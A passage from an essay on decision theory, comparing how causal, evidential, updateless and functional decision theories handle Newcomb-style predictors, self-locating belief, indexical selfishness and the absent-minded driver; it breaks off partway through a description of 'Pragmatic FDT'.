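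We can do the same calculation for Oscar. Against the runner who spares copies that take one box, the policy of one-boxing gives a sum of $1,000,000 + $20,000 = $1,020,000, and two-boxing gives $1,000. Against the prover, one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives $1,000. An updateless agent with Oscar's summed preferences therefore takes one box from both predictors, although Oscar himself takes one box from the runner and both boxes from the prover.

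But the sum doesn't always remove the difference. Suppose another runner tortures copies that take one box, and this is as bad for the copy as losing $2,000,000. One-boxing now gives a sum of −$1,000,000, so the updateless agent takes both boxes from this runner, while still taking one from the prover. She treats them differently because only the runner's method involves torture, and she would do so even if she had no doubt about who she was.

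The translation becomes less obvious when the number of possible selves isn't fixed. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin and runs one copy of you only if it lands tails. The predictor offers the same bet to anyone who exists, original or copy. You lose $4 if the coin landed heads and win $3 if it landed tails, and you value simulated dollars as much as real ones. An agent who adds up her possible selves accepts, because the expected total is 1/2 × (−$4) + 1/2 × ($3 + $3) = $1. An agent who averages over the people in each history declines, because the expected average is 1/2 × (−$4) + 1/2 × $3 = −$0.50. A selfish thirder would also accept, and a selfish halfer would also decline. The choice between adding and averaging therefore determines whether the agent bets, as a rule for self-locating belief otherwise would.

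Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* develops a theory of this general kind, in which people who can't tell which of them they are can make different decisions depending on how selfish or altruistic they are. He claims only that following it brings certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. Wei Dai notes that UDT similarly treats the usual approaches to self-locating belief as different preferences, but he isn't sure that this is right, and he asks where the preferences would come from if it is. Someone who only wants to look after herself has no obvious reason to prefer a sum to an average.

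The sum also works best when all the possible selves are exact copies who will make the same choice. But if your utility function doesn't distinguish between two people who are about to choose differently, it is unclear whose policy you should think of yourself as setting.

### Would a selfish agent keep its preferences?

The main argument against indexical preferences is that an agent who could change them would do so. An example in the comments on *Where do selfish values come from?*, an earlier essay by Wei Dai, illustrates this without a predictor. Somebody is about to copy you, and one of the two resulting people will then choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other.

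You don't yet know which of them you will be. If the chooser keeps the pleasure, you can expect 1/2 × 1 = 0.5 units. If she gives it away, you can expect 1/2 × 2 = 1 unit, so you want her to give it away. But if you turn out to be the chooser and are still indexically selfish, you will keep the single unit. Beforehand, you would therefore give up as much as half a unit to become an agent who would give the pleasure away.

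An agent is reflectively consistent if it wouldn't change its values or its way of making decisions even if it could. Wei Dai's essay describes two agents that aren't reflectively consistent. One cares about its own perceptions, and the other starts out caring about everyone but stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations as it has. An agent whose utility function contains a fixed, detailed description of itself is reflectively consistent, but humans aren't born with such a description in their heads.

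It would be natural to conclude that rational people should give up indexical preferences, but there is more than one way to do that. You could freeze your current preferences by replacing "me" with a detailed description of the person you are now. Or you could decide that becoming selfish was a mistake and go back to what you cared about before you learned who you were. If you went back far enough, you wouldn't be selfish at all. The essay also considers keeping the unstable preferences, perhaps because we value making decisions in a way that isn't too alien to us. It doesn't choose between these options.

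Instability may be less damaging than it sounds. Suppose two couples are each about to adopt a baby, and an agency will decide by lot which of two babies each couple gets. Before the draw, both couples would agree that whichever couple controls a certain fund should give $2,000 to the other couple's child rather than $1,000 to their own. After the draw, each couple would rather help their own child. Their preferences are unstable in the same way as the selfish chooser's, but few people would call their love for their own child a mistake. At most, the example shows that they should have signed an agreement before the draw.

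A defender of UDT can still object that the couples do worse on average without the agreement. That is true, but CDT already has the same drawback in Newcomb's problem, as its advice to sign the one-boxing contract shows. Anyone who counts this against CDT will also reject indexical preferences, while others will see it only as a reason to make commitments.

In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai puts indexical values first in a list of unsolved problems and says he is no longer sure whether UDT is on the right track. He knows of no definitive solution to any of these problems and describes most of them as "wide open".

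### Selfishness in the 2026 dispute over FDT

The same disagreement came up again in 2026, when the blogger Bentham's Bulldog attacked FDT in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. He had often heard its supporters defend one-boxing by saying that you might be the predictor's simulation. He objects first that he knows he isn't the simulation, because he is conscious and we can stipulate that it isn't. His second objection is that decision theory generally assumes you are self-interested, so if he were the simulated algorithm, he would care about "algorithm me" and not about the real person's winnings.

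The objection about self-interest is correct for someone whose *c* is 0. It applies to the attempt to justify one-boxing within CDT, the theory Bentham's Bulldog thinks is probably right. It isn't an objection to FDT, which recommends one-boxing even to people who know they are real.

One defender of FDT answered that he wasn't indexically selfish. If he were in a simulation, he would want the version of himself outside it to be happy too, and the world in general to go well. He agreed that FDT becomes rather incoherent when combined with indexical selfishness, but he thought every other decision theory does as well. He added that if physical facts are all there is, there may be no clear fact about which future person is you, which would make selfishness hard to make sense of.

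If no fact settles whether the copy is you, then "whoever I turn out to be" may not refer to anyone, and indexical preferences rest on a confusion. But that would also undermine the causal argument for one-boxing against the runner, which depends on your being unsure which of the two you are.

Others have suggested that the dispute over cases like the bomb is entirely a difference in preferences. On this view, people who favour the left box care about all their copies equally, and people who favour the right one care only about the copy they find themselves to be. If so, the question of which group is more rational would be largely about words. This explanation fits the bomb and the transparent boxes fairly well, because there one copy makes a sacrifice so that another can benefit. It doesn't fit the case of the twins who each want money only for themselves. Under FDT they should cooperate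 even though neither cares about the other, so FDT can't just be CDT with more altruistic preferences.

Bentham's Bulldog himself defines utility as the amount of whatever you are trying to get. By that definition, decision theory doesn't assume self-interest. A causalist may care about her original, "algorithm me" or a charity, and she can use CDT to decide how to act on any of these preferences.

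## Whether every prediction can be treated as a simulation

Clara pays to replace the prover with the runner because she might be the copy that the runner simulates, but she knows she isn't the prover's proof. If she could reason as though the prover had simulated her too, she would take only one box whichever of them predicted her, and she wouldn't pay for the swap. She would still be a causal decision theorist. To reason this way about any predictor, she would need a general method for deciding how confident to be that she is inside the forecast and what her act would achieve there. Given those beliefs, CDT should then recommend the same acts as the policy with the highest expected value before the problem begins. Economists had solved this problem for exact copies by 1997.

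### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads somewhere disastrous (worth 0 to him), the second leads home (worth 4), and if he misses both he spends the night in a motel (worth 1). The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other. The driver at one exit is much like a copy of the driver at the other, even though the problem involves no predictor. They have the same evidence and follow the same policy, and neither can tell which he is.

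If the driver can't randomise, he can't get home, because any plan to exit takes him off at the first exit. His best plan is to keep driving. But when he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now therefore seems worth 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 4 = 2, so he wants to abandon the plan.

If the driver randomises, continuing with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Over many trips with this policy, he would reach the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so Piccione and Rubinstein say that when he reaches an exit, he should assign probability 0.6 to being at the first and 0.4 to being at the second. This applies thirding to a case where the number of decisions depends on the policy.

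Suppose he assumes that he follows the plan at the other exit, and asks only what to do at this one. Leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues and this is the first exit, he will reach the second, where the plan is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. If he continues and this is the second, he gets the motel, which is worth 1. Continuing is also worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

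A policy is ratifiable if, assuming you follow it on every other occasion, each act it might have you perform now has at least as high a causal expected value as any alternative. So if the policy mixes several acts, they must tie for best. In what follows, CDT permits a policy if and only if it is ratifiable.

The driver's plan is stable only if he holds his behaviour at the other exit fixed. If he imagined choosing a new probability for both exits while keeping his 0.6 credence, he would want to continue only a third of the time, and would again depart from the plan. Under CDT he holds the other exit fixed, because what he does now has no effect on how he decides there.

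Piccione and Rubinstein show that the driver's case is typical. If everything that depends on your policy is an exact copy of you, CDT with thirding permits every ex ante optimal policy. Suppose you shift your policy very slightly towards some act. You will hardly ever depart from the old policy twice, so nearly all the change in expected value comes from single departures. You can calculate it by multiplying the effect of departing on each possible occasion by the expected number of times you face that occasion, then adding up the results. A thirder's credences are these expected numbers, scaled to sum to 1. So if a thirder expected departing now to be an improvement, a slight shift in policy would also have been an improvement, and the original policy couldn't have been optimal.

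We can check this for the driver. At the first exit, he gains 4 − 3*p* by continuing rather than leaving. At the second exit, which he reaches with probability *p*, he loses 3 by continuing. His expected total gain is 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of his expected payoff and is zero at *p* = 2/3. A halfer would give the first exit a credence of 2/3, so continuing would seem worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3. He would then want to drive past every exit, so CDT would not permit the best plan.

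Updateless decision theory chooses the policy with the highest ex ante value. For agents without memory, CDT with thirding permits every policy UDT recommends, but it can also permit worse ones. Suppose a driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second, and 2 for missing both. The best policy is always to continue. But a driver who expects to leave at every exit knows he must be at the first, and thinks that if he continued, he would leave at the second and get nothing. Always leaving is therefore ratifiable too. UDT avoids this because it can choose for both exits together, which CDT can't do.

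### Replacing a predictor with samples

Cooper and colleagues ask whether this result extends to predictors that don't contain copies. They start from the predictor's dependence function *F*(*p*), where *p* is again the probability that you take one box.

The predictor could run you *N* times, record which act you performed each time, and apply a fixed rule, possibly one involving chance, to the list. If this procedure would fill the box with probability *F*(*p*) for every *p*, you can reason as though she used it. Everything that depends on you is then a copy, and the 1997 result applies.

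If you take one box with probability *p*, a predictor who is right 75% of the time whichever act you choose fills the box with probability *F*(*p*) = 0.25 + 0.5*p*. A simulator can imitate her with one sample of your choice, by filling the box with probability 0.75 if the sample is one-boxing and 0.25 if it is two-boxing. To imitate a predictor who fills the box with probability *p*², the simulator needs two independent samples and fills the box only if both are one-boxing.

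This doesn't work for every function. A particular list in which *k* of the *N* samples take one box has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, so whatever the rule is, *F* must be a sum of such terms with no negative coefficients. So must the probability that the box is empty. Cooper and colleagues prove that this is also sufficient. You can replace a predictor with samples exactly when her dependence function is a polynomial that you can write with non-negative coefficients. (The coefficients in question are those of the version written in both *p* and 1 − *p*. The same function may have minus signs when written in *p* alone.)

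The function *F*(*p*) = 4*p*(1 − *p*), for example, fails the test. A predictor with this function always fills the box for someone who decides by tossing a fair coin and always leaves it empty for someone whose choice is certain. No sampler can imitate her perfectly. If all the samples agree, the sampler must leave the box empty, because someone whose choice is certain would produce the same samples. But a coin-tosser's ten samples will also all agree about once in 512 games, and the sampler will then leave the box empty when the predictor would have filled it.

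But she can come close. Suppose she takes 100 samples, works out the proportion that took one box, and applies *F* to it. The coin-tosser then finds a full box 99% of the time. Cooper and colleagues show that the same method works for any continuous *F*, and that as the number of samples grows, the best policies in the approximate problems converge on those in the original. CDT permits the best policy in each approximate problem, so it permits policies arbitrarily close to the best ones in the original.

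It may also permit bad policies. An approximation can stay very close to *F* while fluctuating around it, and these fluctuations can give the ex ante value new peaks and troughs. CDT permits the policy at each of them. In a simple problem, a perverse choice of approximations can make any policy the limit of policies that CDT permits. The best policies differ from the rest because they are limits of permitted policies whichever approximations you choose.

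### Models that fit only where you are

To test whether a policy is ratifiable, you only need to know what would happen if you departed from it slightly. A model of the predictor therefore needs to match the value and slope of her dependence function at the policy you expect to follow, but can be wrong everywhere else. Cooper and colleagues show that such a local model exists whenever the dependence function is differentiable, that is, has a well-defined slope at every policy.

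The predictor who rewards indecision leaves the opaque box empty if you are certain to take both boxes, but if you took one box once in a million games, she would fill it about four times in a million. A model with four samples reproduces this if she fills the box when any of them takes one box. You should then be 4/5 confident that you are a sample, so one-boxing has an expected gain of 4/5 × $1,000,000 − 1/5 × $1,000 = $799,800. If you were instead certain to take one box, the model would still have four samples, but she would fill the box if any of them took both. One-boxing would then have an expected loss of $800,200. CDT therefore rules out both certain one-boxing and certain two-boxing, and permits only taking one box with probability 0.499875, which is also the best policy and worth about $1,000,500.

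Strangely, your beliefs about the predictor's simulations change with what you expect to do. Cooper and colleagues treat your policy as evidence about which simulations she runs, not as a cause of them.

Their last proposal, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, doesn't mention simulations. It gives each process that depends on you a weight ρ, which measures how strongly the process responds to your policy, and a function τ, which specifies what your act becomes if you are that process. Let *a* be 1 for one-boxing and 0 for two-boxing. For a very small ε, the weight and the function must satisfy

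*F*(*p* + ε(*a* − *p*)) ≈ *F*(*p*) + ερ(τ(*a*) − *F*(*p*)).

So when your policy moves slightly towards an act *a*, the process moves towards τ(*a*) at ρ times the rate. Your credence that you are a given process is proportional to its weight multiplied by the number of times you expect it to act.

For example, suppose you expect to take one box from a predictor who is right 75% of the time. The smallest weight that works for the forecast is 2/3, and the original has a weight of 1, so your credence that you are the forecast should be (2/3)/(1 + 2/3) = 0.4. If you are the forecast, she fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 when you take one box and leaves it empty when you take both. One-boxing then has an expected gain of 0.4 × $750,000 − 0.6 × $1,000 = $299,400.

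Cooper and colleagues prove that if *F* is differentiable, CDT with these beliefs permits a policy exactly when no slight shift towards any act would raise its ex ante value. It therefore always permits the best policy. If a model with *N* samples exists, a weight of *N* produces the same beliefs as the model. But a weight can't always be interpreted as a number of copies. For one function they construct, a weight of 2 is enough, although any simulation model would need more than two copies on average.

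### The twin who wakes up twice

The method is easiest to assess in a problem where the best policy isn't obvious. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank. Each must decide whether to cooperate by keeping quiet or defect by testifying against the other. Theodora decides twice, because she takes a drug that makes her forget the first time. If she defects either time, her testimony incriminates Dorothea.

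Dorothea's utility is 3 if everybody cooperates, 5 if only she defects, 0 if she cooperates and Theodora defects, and 2 if they both defect. So defecting always gains her 2, and Theodora's cooperating both times gains her 3. Dorothea thinks that Theodora reasons much as she does but is less decisive. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, then each time Theodora wakes up, she cooperates with probability

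*F*(*p*) = 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³.

This equals 1/6 when *p* is 0, 1/2 when *p* is 1/2, and 5/6 when *p* is 1. Dorothea's expected utility is therefore 2(1 − *p*) + 3*F*(*p*)², with *F*(*p*) squared because Theodora must cooperate twice.

Although *F* has a minus sign in it, we can rewrite it as

*F*(*p*) = (5/6)*p*³ + (5/2)*p*²(1 − *p*) + (1/2)*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1/6)(1 − *p*)³.

All the coefficients are now positive, so a sample model exists. Each time Theodora wakes up, she runs three copies of Dorothea. With probability 5/6 she does what the majority do, and with probability 1/6 she does the opposite. Over the two awakenings there are six samples and one real Dorothea, so a thirder in Dorothea's position should be 6/7 confident that she is a sample.

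If Dorothea is a sample, cooperating makes a difference only if the other two samples in her group disagree, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). It then raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on this awakening from 1/6 to 5/6. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability *F*(*p*), and it is then worth 3. If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs her 2. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore

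6/7 × 3 × (2/3) × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × *F*(*p*) − 1/7 × 2 = [24*p*(1 − *p*)*F*(*p*) − 2]/7.

CDT permits a mixed policy only where this is zero, which happens when *p* is about 0.36 or 0.88. It also permits defecting with certainty, because if *p* is 0 the other samples never disagree and cooperating only makes her worse off. The same is true if *p* is 1, so CDT doesn't permit cooperating with certainty.

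| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Does CDT permit it? | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | Yes | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | Yes | 2.19 |
| 1 | No | 2.08 |

The list includes the best policy, as the theorem guarantees, but it also includes the worst policy available to her. Her expected utility is lowest at 0.36, so its slope is zero there, as it is at the maximum.

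Dorothea might reasonably rule out 0.36 because it is unstable. If she expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating would look better than defecting, and she would move further away. But always defecting is stable. If she starts out expecting to cooperate less than 36% of the time and keeps adjusting towards whichever act looks better, she will end up there. The theorem therefore shows that CDT won't recommend abandoning the best policy once she has settled on it, but it doesn't show how she can reach that policy.

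This difficulty disappears when the dependence function is a straight line. The ex ante value then has the same slope everywhere, so CDT with these beliefs permits only one-boxing against a perfect prover or the predictor who is right 75% of the time.

### Different credences, the same policies

Many sets of beliefs satisfy the requirements. If three samples are enough to imitate a predictor, so are four, because the extra one can be ignored. The next table describes a predictor who is right 75% of the time, as seen by someone who expects to take one box. The first row repeats a thirder's figures for the coin-tossing predictor.

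| How you model the predictor | Credence that you are in the forecast | How much your act changes the chance of a full box if you are | Expected gain from one-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| She tosses a coin and runs a copy on tails | 1/3 | 100 percentage points | about $332,667 |
| No copies, with a weight of 2/3 | 2/5 | 75 points | $299,400 |
| One copy, which she follows imperfectly | 1/2 | 50 points | $249,500 |
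| Ten copies, nine of which she ignores | 10/11 | 5 points on average | about $45,364 |

The credences differ widely, but CDT recommends taking one box under every model. This is because, in each row, multiplying the odds that you are in the forecast by the effect your act would have there gives 0.5, the slope of *F*. A higher credence is offset by a smaller effect. Cooper and colleagues show that, in general, CDT permits the same policies whichever model you use, and that these policies depend only on how the ex ante value changes with *p*.

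This result is very welcome for a causalist who wants method-independence. The runner and a prover who fills the box with probability *p* have the same dependence function, so CDT with these beliefs permits the same policies against both. This holds even if the causalist is wrong about how many copies there are. However, the framework assigns utilities only to outcomes of the whole game, so it assumes that a sample wants whatever the original wants.

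### Predictors that don't fit

The runner who stops her copy just before it acts doesn't need samples, because she reads *p* directly. Cooper and colleagues reject a natural model of her, in which she treats your act as your whole policy if you are the copy, because it can rule out the best policy.

Treating a prediction as a simulation can give the wrong answer when the predictor rewards indecision. If you might be her copy and she treats your act as your policy, she will leave the box empty whether you take one box or both, because either choice looks like certainty. Your choice therefore makes no difference if you are the copy, and taking both gains you $1,000 if you are the original. CDT then recommends two-boxing, which is worth $1,000, although randomising nearly evenly is worth about $1,000,500. To get the right answer, you have to reason as though your act were one of several samples,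 even if you know that she ran you once and took no samples.

The results also require the original and the samples to randomise independently. Someone who simulates you carefully might violate this by copying even the coin in your pocket, so that it lands the same way for you and the copy. This is harmless in Newcomb's problem. But suppose that the seller of the two $1 boxes simulates you, puts $3 in whichever box the copy doesn't buy, and chooses a box at random if the copy buys neither. If your coin and the copy's are independent, you should buy a box at random, because you will gain $0.50 on average. If the coins always match, you will buy the same box as the copy and find it empty, so you should buy neither. CDT can't permit you to refuse both boxes, because if you expected to refuse, you would think that each box had an even chance of containing $3, and that buying one would gain you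 $0.50 on average.

The most serious limit concerns predictors whose behaviour changes abruptly when your probability of acting changes slightly. Cooper and colleagues imagine that you have a bottle of wine, which a predictor poisoned yesterday if there was any chance that you would drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. If *p* is the probability that you drink, the probability of poison is 0 when *p* is 0 and 1 when *p* is even slightly above 0, so the best policy is never to drink.

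Suppose that you expect never to drink. If you are the real person, the wine is safe and you would enjoy it. If you are somehow inside the prediction, your act makes no difference, because the real person won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. So drinking is better as long as you give any credence to being real, and CDT doesn't permit the best policy.

This argument rules out every theory of self-locating belief that is "faithful" and not "fanciful". A theory is faithful if, whenever an exact copy of you has some chance of existing, you give some credence to being that copy and believe that choosing an act makes the copy more likely to perform it. Here the copy is the person holding the bottle. A theory is fanciful if it ever assigns credence to being in a situation that your policy makes impossible. To justify not drinking the wine, you would have to doubt that you could be the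 person holding the bottle, doubt that deciding to drink makes you more likely to drink, or believe that the wine might contain poison even though your policy guarantees that it doesn't. Generalised Generalised Thirding is faithful and not fanciful, so no choice of weights could extend it to this case.

It isn't obvious how much this should worry a causalist. A predictor who relied on samples couldn't distinguish never drinking from drinking once in a trillion years. Suppose she ran 1,000 copies and poisoned the wine if any of them drank. The best policy would then be to drink about once in 200,000 games, and CDT would permit it. Only a predictor who can read your policy with perfect precision poses a problem. But the prover can do this with a simple program, and method-independence was supposed to apply to her too.

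Dropping the two conditions doesn't avoid the problem either. Suppose a predictor calculates your probability of some act and rounds it down to the nearest percentage point. Her dependence function is a step function, and with finer rounding it can be as close as you like to *F*(*p*) = *p*. Cooper and colleagues show that a theory that always permitted the best policy against such predictors would sometimes have to treat your act as making no difference to anything. It would then permit every policy that gives every act some chance, however bad the policy was.

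### Are these credences beliefs?

When Clara faces the runner, her credence that she is a copy concerns an ordinary question. A copy of her may be running on a computer, and she doesn't know whether she is that copy or the original. If a forecast is made without running her, and she gives a credence of 2/5 to being that forecast, it is much less clear what she is uncertain about.

She might accept the number as a real belief if she thought that something only had to depend on her choice to be her. Some participants in the forum debate about functionalism and prediction like this view because "Who might I be?" and "What depends on my decision?" would then have the same answer, and you wouldn't need a separate theory of which things are candidates for being you. Their opponents think that far too many things would meet this condition, and that a theory of consciousness should determine the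 candidates. The first group reply that they can't see what could ever settle which things those are.

Even if they are right, they have explained only why Clara should give the forecast *some* credence, not why it should be 2/5 instead of 1/2 or 10/11. A thirder has a reason to say 1/3 when a predictor tosses a coin and runs a copy on tails. But if nobody runs a copy, the dependence function fixes only the product of the odds and the effect, so Clara can choose almost any odds as long as she adjusts the effect to keep the product the same.

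Beliefs about who you are also affect other decisions. If Clara were 10/11 confident that she was a sample about to be deleted, she should refuse an even bet that she would be alive this evening, at least if she cared about winning it for herself. If she chose a different model, she might accept the bet. Nobody who uses these credences to decide how many boxes to take seems willing to use them to decide whether to take a bet like that.

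The predictor who rewards indecision is a more extreme example. The best policy is to take one box with probability 0.499875. The smallest weight that works for this policy is about 8,000, so Clara would have to be at least 99.98% sure that she was the forecast. If she expected to toss a fair coin instead, the weight could be zero, and she could be certain that she was not the forecast. It is hard to believe that changing a probability by about a hundredth of a percentage point should reverse her opinion about whether she is the forecast.

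Clara's credences depend on her policy, but that alone isn't a fair objection. The absent-minded driver's credences also depend on his policy, and for a good reason, since it affects how often he reaches the second exit. Clara also isn't free to believe whatever would justify the act she prefers, because Cooper and colleagues require a theory of self-locating belief to ignore the utility function. The difference is that the driver's policy changes how many times he makes the decision, while the prover runs no copies of Clara whatever her policy is.

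The treatment of evidence is the clearest sign that these are not ordinary beliefs. Cooper and colleagues allow an agent to give credence to being in situations where she would see something different from what she sees. They explain that CDT may otherwise fail to permit the best policy, for instance when two twins who choose alike are wearing shoes of different colours. A twin who looks down and sees brown shoes would then have to give some credence to being the twin in black ones. This is a sensible way to calculate how their choices are connected, but it is false as a belief, because she can see that her shoes are brown.

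If the credences are bookkeeping, the theorems still show that we can write the local effect of a policy on its ex ante value as a CDT calculation, for any predictor whose dependence function is smooth. But Clara then needs a reason to act on that calculation when she faces the prover. She can't appeal to the possibility that she is the forecast, because she doesn't believe it. She could appeal to the ex ante value of one-boxing, but then she could act on that value directly, without the credences.

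## Which predictors depend on the decision itself

A dependence function gives a predictor's behaviour for each policy you might have, and Cooper and colleagues take that function as given. For the runner and the prover, the function is easy to work out, because both would have made a different forecast if your procedure had returned a different answer. It is much less clear for a predictor who never looks at your procedure. So people who agree that a predictor's method shouldn't matter in itself can still disagree about how many boxes to take from her.

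### A gene that goes with two-boxing

Suppose that half of all people carry a certain gene, and that 99.9% of carriers take both boxes while 99.9% of non-carriers take one. A predictor tests your DNA at birth and fills your opaque box if you lack the gene, so it is right 99.9% of the time. EDT values one-boxing at $999,000 and two-boxing at $2,000, the same values it would assign if an equally accurate predictor simulated you.

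If 2,000 people face her, we should expect results like these:

| | Number of people | Winnings of each |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers who take both boxes | 999 | $1,000 |
| Carriers who take one box | 1 | $0 |
| Non-carriers who take one box | 999 | $1,000,000 |
| Non-carriers who take both boxes | 1 | $1,001,000 |

The one-boxers are far richer on average. But the only carrier who took one box did worse than every other carrier, and the only non-carrier who took both did better than every other non-carrier. If the predictor instead simulated people and made only rare, random mistakes, one-boxers would do much better than two-boxers within each group, however we grouped people by their genes.

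A predictor's accuracy is how often her forecasts match people's choices, which doesn't determine what she would have forecast if you had decided differently. Suppose someone with a gene linked to two-boxing stays up all night reading about decision theory and, to her own surprise, decides to take one box. If the predictor relied on a genetic test, it came out positive decades ago, so the box is empty. If the predictor ran a simulation instead, the simulated copy also stayed up all night and decided to take one box, so the box is full.

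This difference does not depend on when the predictors do their work. Either would get the same result if she waited until after you had chosen. If you had followed a different procedure, the copy would have chosen differently and the gene test would have come out the same, whenever the predictors ran them.

As with the contract to one-box, nothing you do after your birth can influence a DNA test done at birth, so CDT recommends two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues add that if you imagine choosing your own genes before you were born, CDT would favour the genes that go with one-boxing. EDT recommends one-boxing in all these cases. Cooper and colleagues' own framework evaluates policies as EDT does, and does not specify what mechanism, causal or otherwise, connects a policy with a prediction.

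"Each policy you might have" can be read evidentially or functionally. On the evidential reading, the gene reader fills the box with probability 0.999 if you are a one-boxer and 0.001 if you are a two-boxer, so her dependence function is almost the same as the runner's. On the functional reading, we ask what she would do if your procedure returned something else but your genes stayed the same, and her function is flat. If you don't know whether you carry the gene, the box then has a 50% chance of being full whatever you decide, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Method-independence requires treating her like the runner only on the evidential reading, and the theorems don't settle which reading to use.

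### Scots and the English

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that FDT seems to recommend two-boxing when the predictor isn't running or representing your decision procedure. For example, she might know only your nationality, and predict from the fact that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Or she might have painted the transparent box green because she knows that green is your favourite colour and you will struggle to leave the box behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, even though the intuition in favour of one-boxing was supposed to motivate the theory. He doesn't think this intuition ever depended on whether the predictor was running a simulation.

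He also mentions a predictor who knows how you have acted in the past, but she may belong in a different group. If she has a record of what you did when you last faced the same boxes with the same information, and your procedure hasn't changed, she is the archivist, and her forecast does depend on what your procedure returns.

Several readers of MacAskill's critique replied that two-boxing is the right answer to the nationality predictor. An Englishman who knows the predictor's method can't get the million, so he can only choose between $1,000 and nothing. EDT also recommends two-boxing, since he already knows that he is English and his choice gives him no further evidence about the box. EDT and FDT give different answers in the gene reader case only because you don't know whether you carry the gene.

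Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of the critique, suggests distinguishing evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones. When both boxes are transparent, your choice is no evidence about their contents, because you can already see them, but the forecast may still depend on your decision procedure. The problem is then functional but not evidential. The gene reader's problem is evidential but not functional, and Demski thinks defenders of FDT can happily take both boxes there. This seems right, but it means they can no longer defend one-boxing just by pointing out that one-boxers end up richer, because one-boxers also end up richer when they face the gene reader.

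Demski thinks a forecast based on nationality can depend on your decision. Suppose you are a Scot who takes both boxes, partly because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If you had decided to take one box, the rest of that 10% might have done so too. Now suppose the predictor forecasts whatever most Scots choose. If 55% of them take both boxes, a switch by your 10% would lower the figure to 45% and reverse her forecast. If 80% take both, the switch would only lower it to 70%, and her forecast would stay the same.

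### A gradual series of predictors

MacAskill also objects that FDT must draw a sharp line where there isn't one. He imagines a physical process, such as a lesion, that makes people one-box and also causes money to appear in their opaque boxes. FDT treats this as a mere statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. He then adds another agent, who inspects the lesion and puts in the money when she sees that it will make you one-box. MacAskill expects defenders of FDT to recommend one-boxing here, and finds it arbitrary that involving another agent should matter so much. Finally, he imagines the process gradually becoming more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing, and he finds it very implausible that a tiny physical change could make that difference.

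Involving another agent doesn't necessarily make a difference. Someone who only inspects the lesion is in the same position as the gene reader, and FDT can also recommend two-boxing against her.

The gradual series is harder to deal with. Demski replies that every theory on which you maximise expected value has such jumps. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a very small change can reverse their order. Another reader compares this to choosing between two hotels, where a tiny change in price can affect where you stay.

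These replies work well if the dependence is a matter of degree. Let *r* be your credence that the forecast follows your decision, and suppose that otherwise the contents of the box have nothing to do with it. The expected gain from one-boxing is

*r* × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

As *r* rises from 0 to 1, the gain rises smoothly from −$1,000 to $999,000. The recommendation changes at *r* = 1/1000, where both acts are equally good, so you would lose very little by choosing the wrong one near that point.

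But *r* only measures your uncertainty. If there is a sharp fact about whether a predictor is running your procedure, a tiny change to her could still raise the true gain of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. Hotel prices don't jump like that. CDT does have jumps this large, since signing a contract to one-box gains you $999,000 if you sign a second before the predictor studies you, but loses you $1,000 if you sign a second afterwards. However, a causalist can explain this jump by a physical fact, whether you signed in time. MacAskill doubts that any such fact could explain the jump in FDT.

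### Calculators with reversed signs

He argues for this doubt with an example of two calculators. One is ordinary. The other comes from a foreign country and works the same way, except that it shows a minus sign whenever you would expect none and omits it whenever you would expect one. If you enter 6288 + 1048, the foreign calculator displays −7336.

Whether the two calculators are running the same algorithm depends on what the minus sign means. If it means what it usually means, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign of the answer. If people in that country use it to mark positive numbers, both calculators are just adding. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which algorithm the foreign calculator is running. If he is right, whether the runner's machine ran your procedure would also depend on how we chose to interpret its outputs, and FDT would recommend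 one box under some interpretations and two under others.

If we allow any interpretation we like, we may also find your procedure in far too many places. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match it. FDT would then tell you to consider how the economy would change if you took both boxes, which is plainly irrelevant.

Demski accepts that this is a serious obstacle, and that a satisfactory theory mustn't imply that the economy is running your procedure. But he thinks we have other reasons to need facts about which computations are running. For example, if whether an animal is suffering depends on what its brain computes, then what it computes can't just be a matter of interpretation. This argument won't persuade anyone who denies that suffering depends on computation.

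Demski also argues that CDT has a similar gap, because it takes the causal structure of a problem as given and doesn't explain how you could learn it. Suppose a robot repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever it cooperates, the simulation cooperates too. Demski suspects the robot would find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than to work out that the two run on separate computers and have no effect on each other. He once argued that CDT also needs an account of logically impossible choices, because physics is mathematics, but he later withdrew that argument.

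### Equivalences you can use

Pragmatic FDT, a version of the theory from July 2026, tries to avoid the question of when two algorithms are really the same. An agent who follows it decides in four steps:

1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much it is worth.
2. She looks for parts of the world that are probably equivalent to her own decision process.
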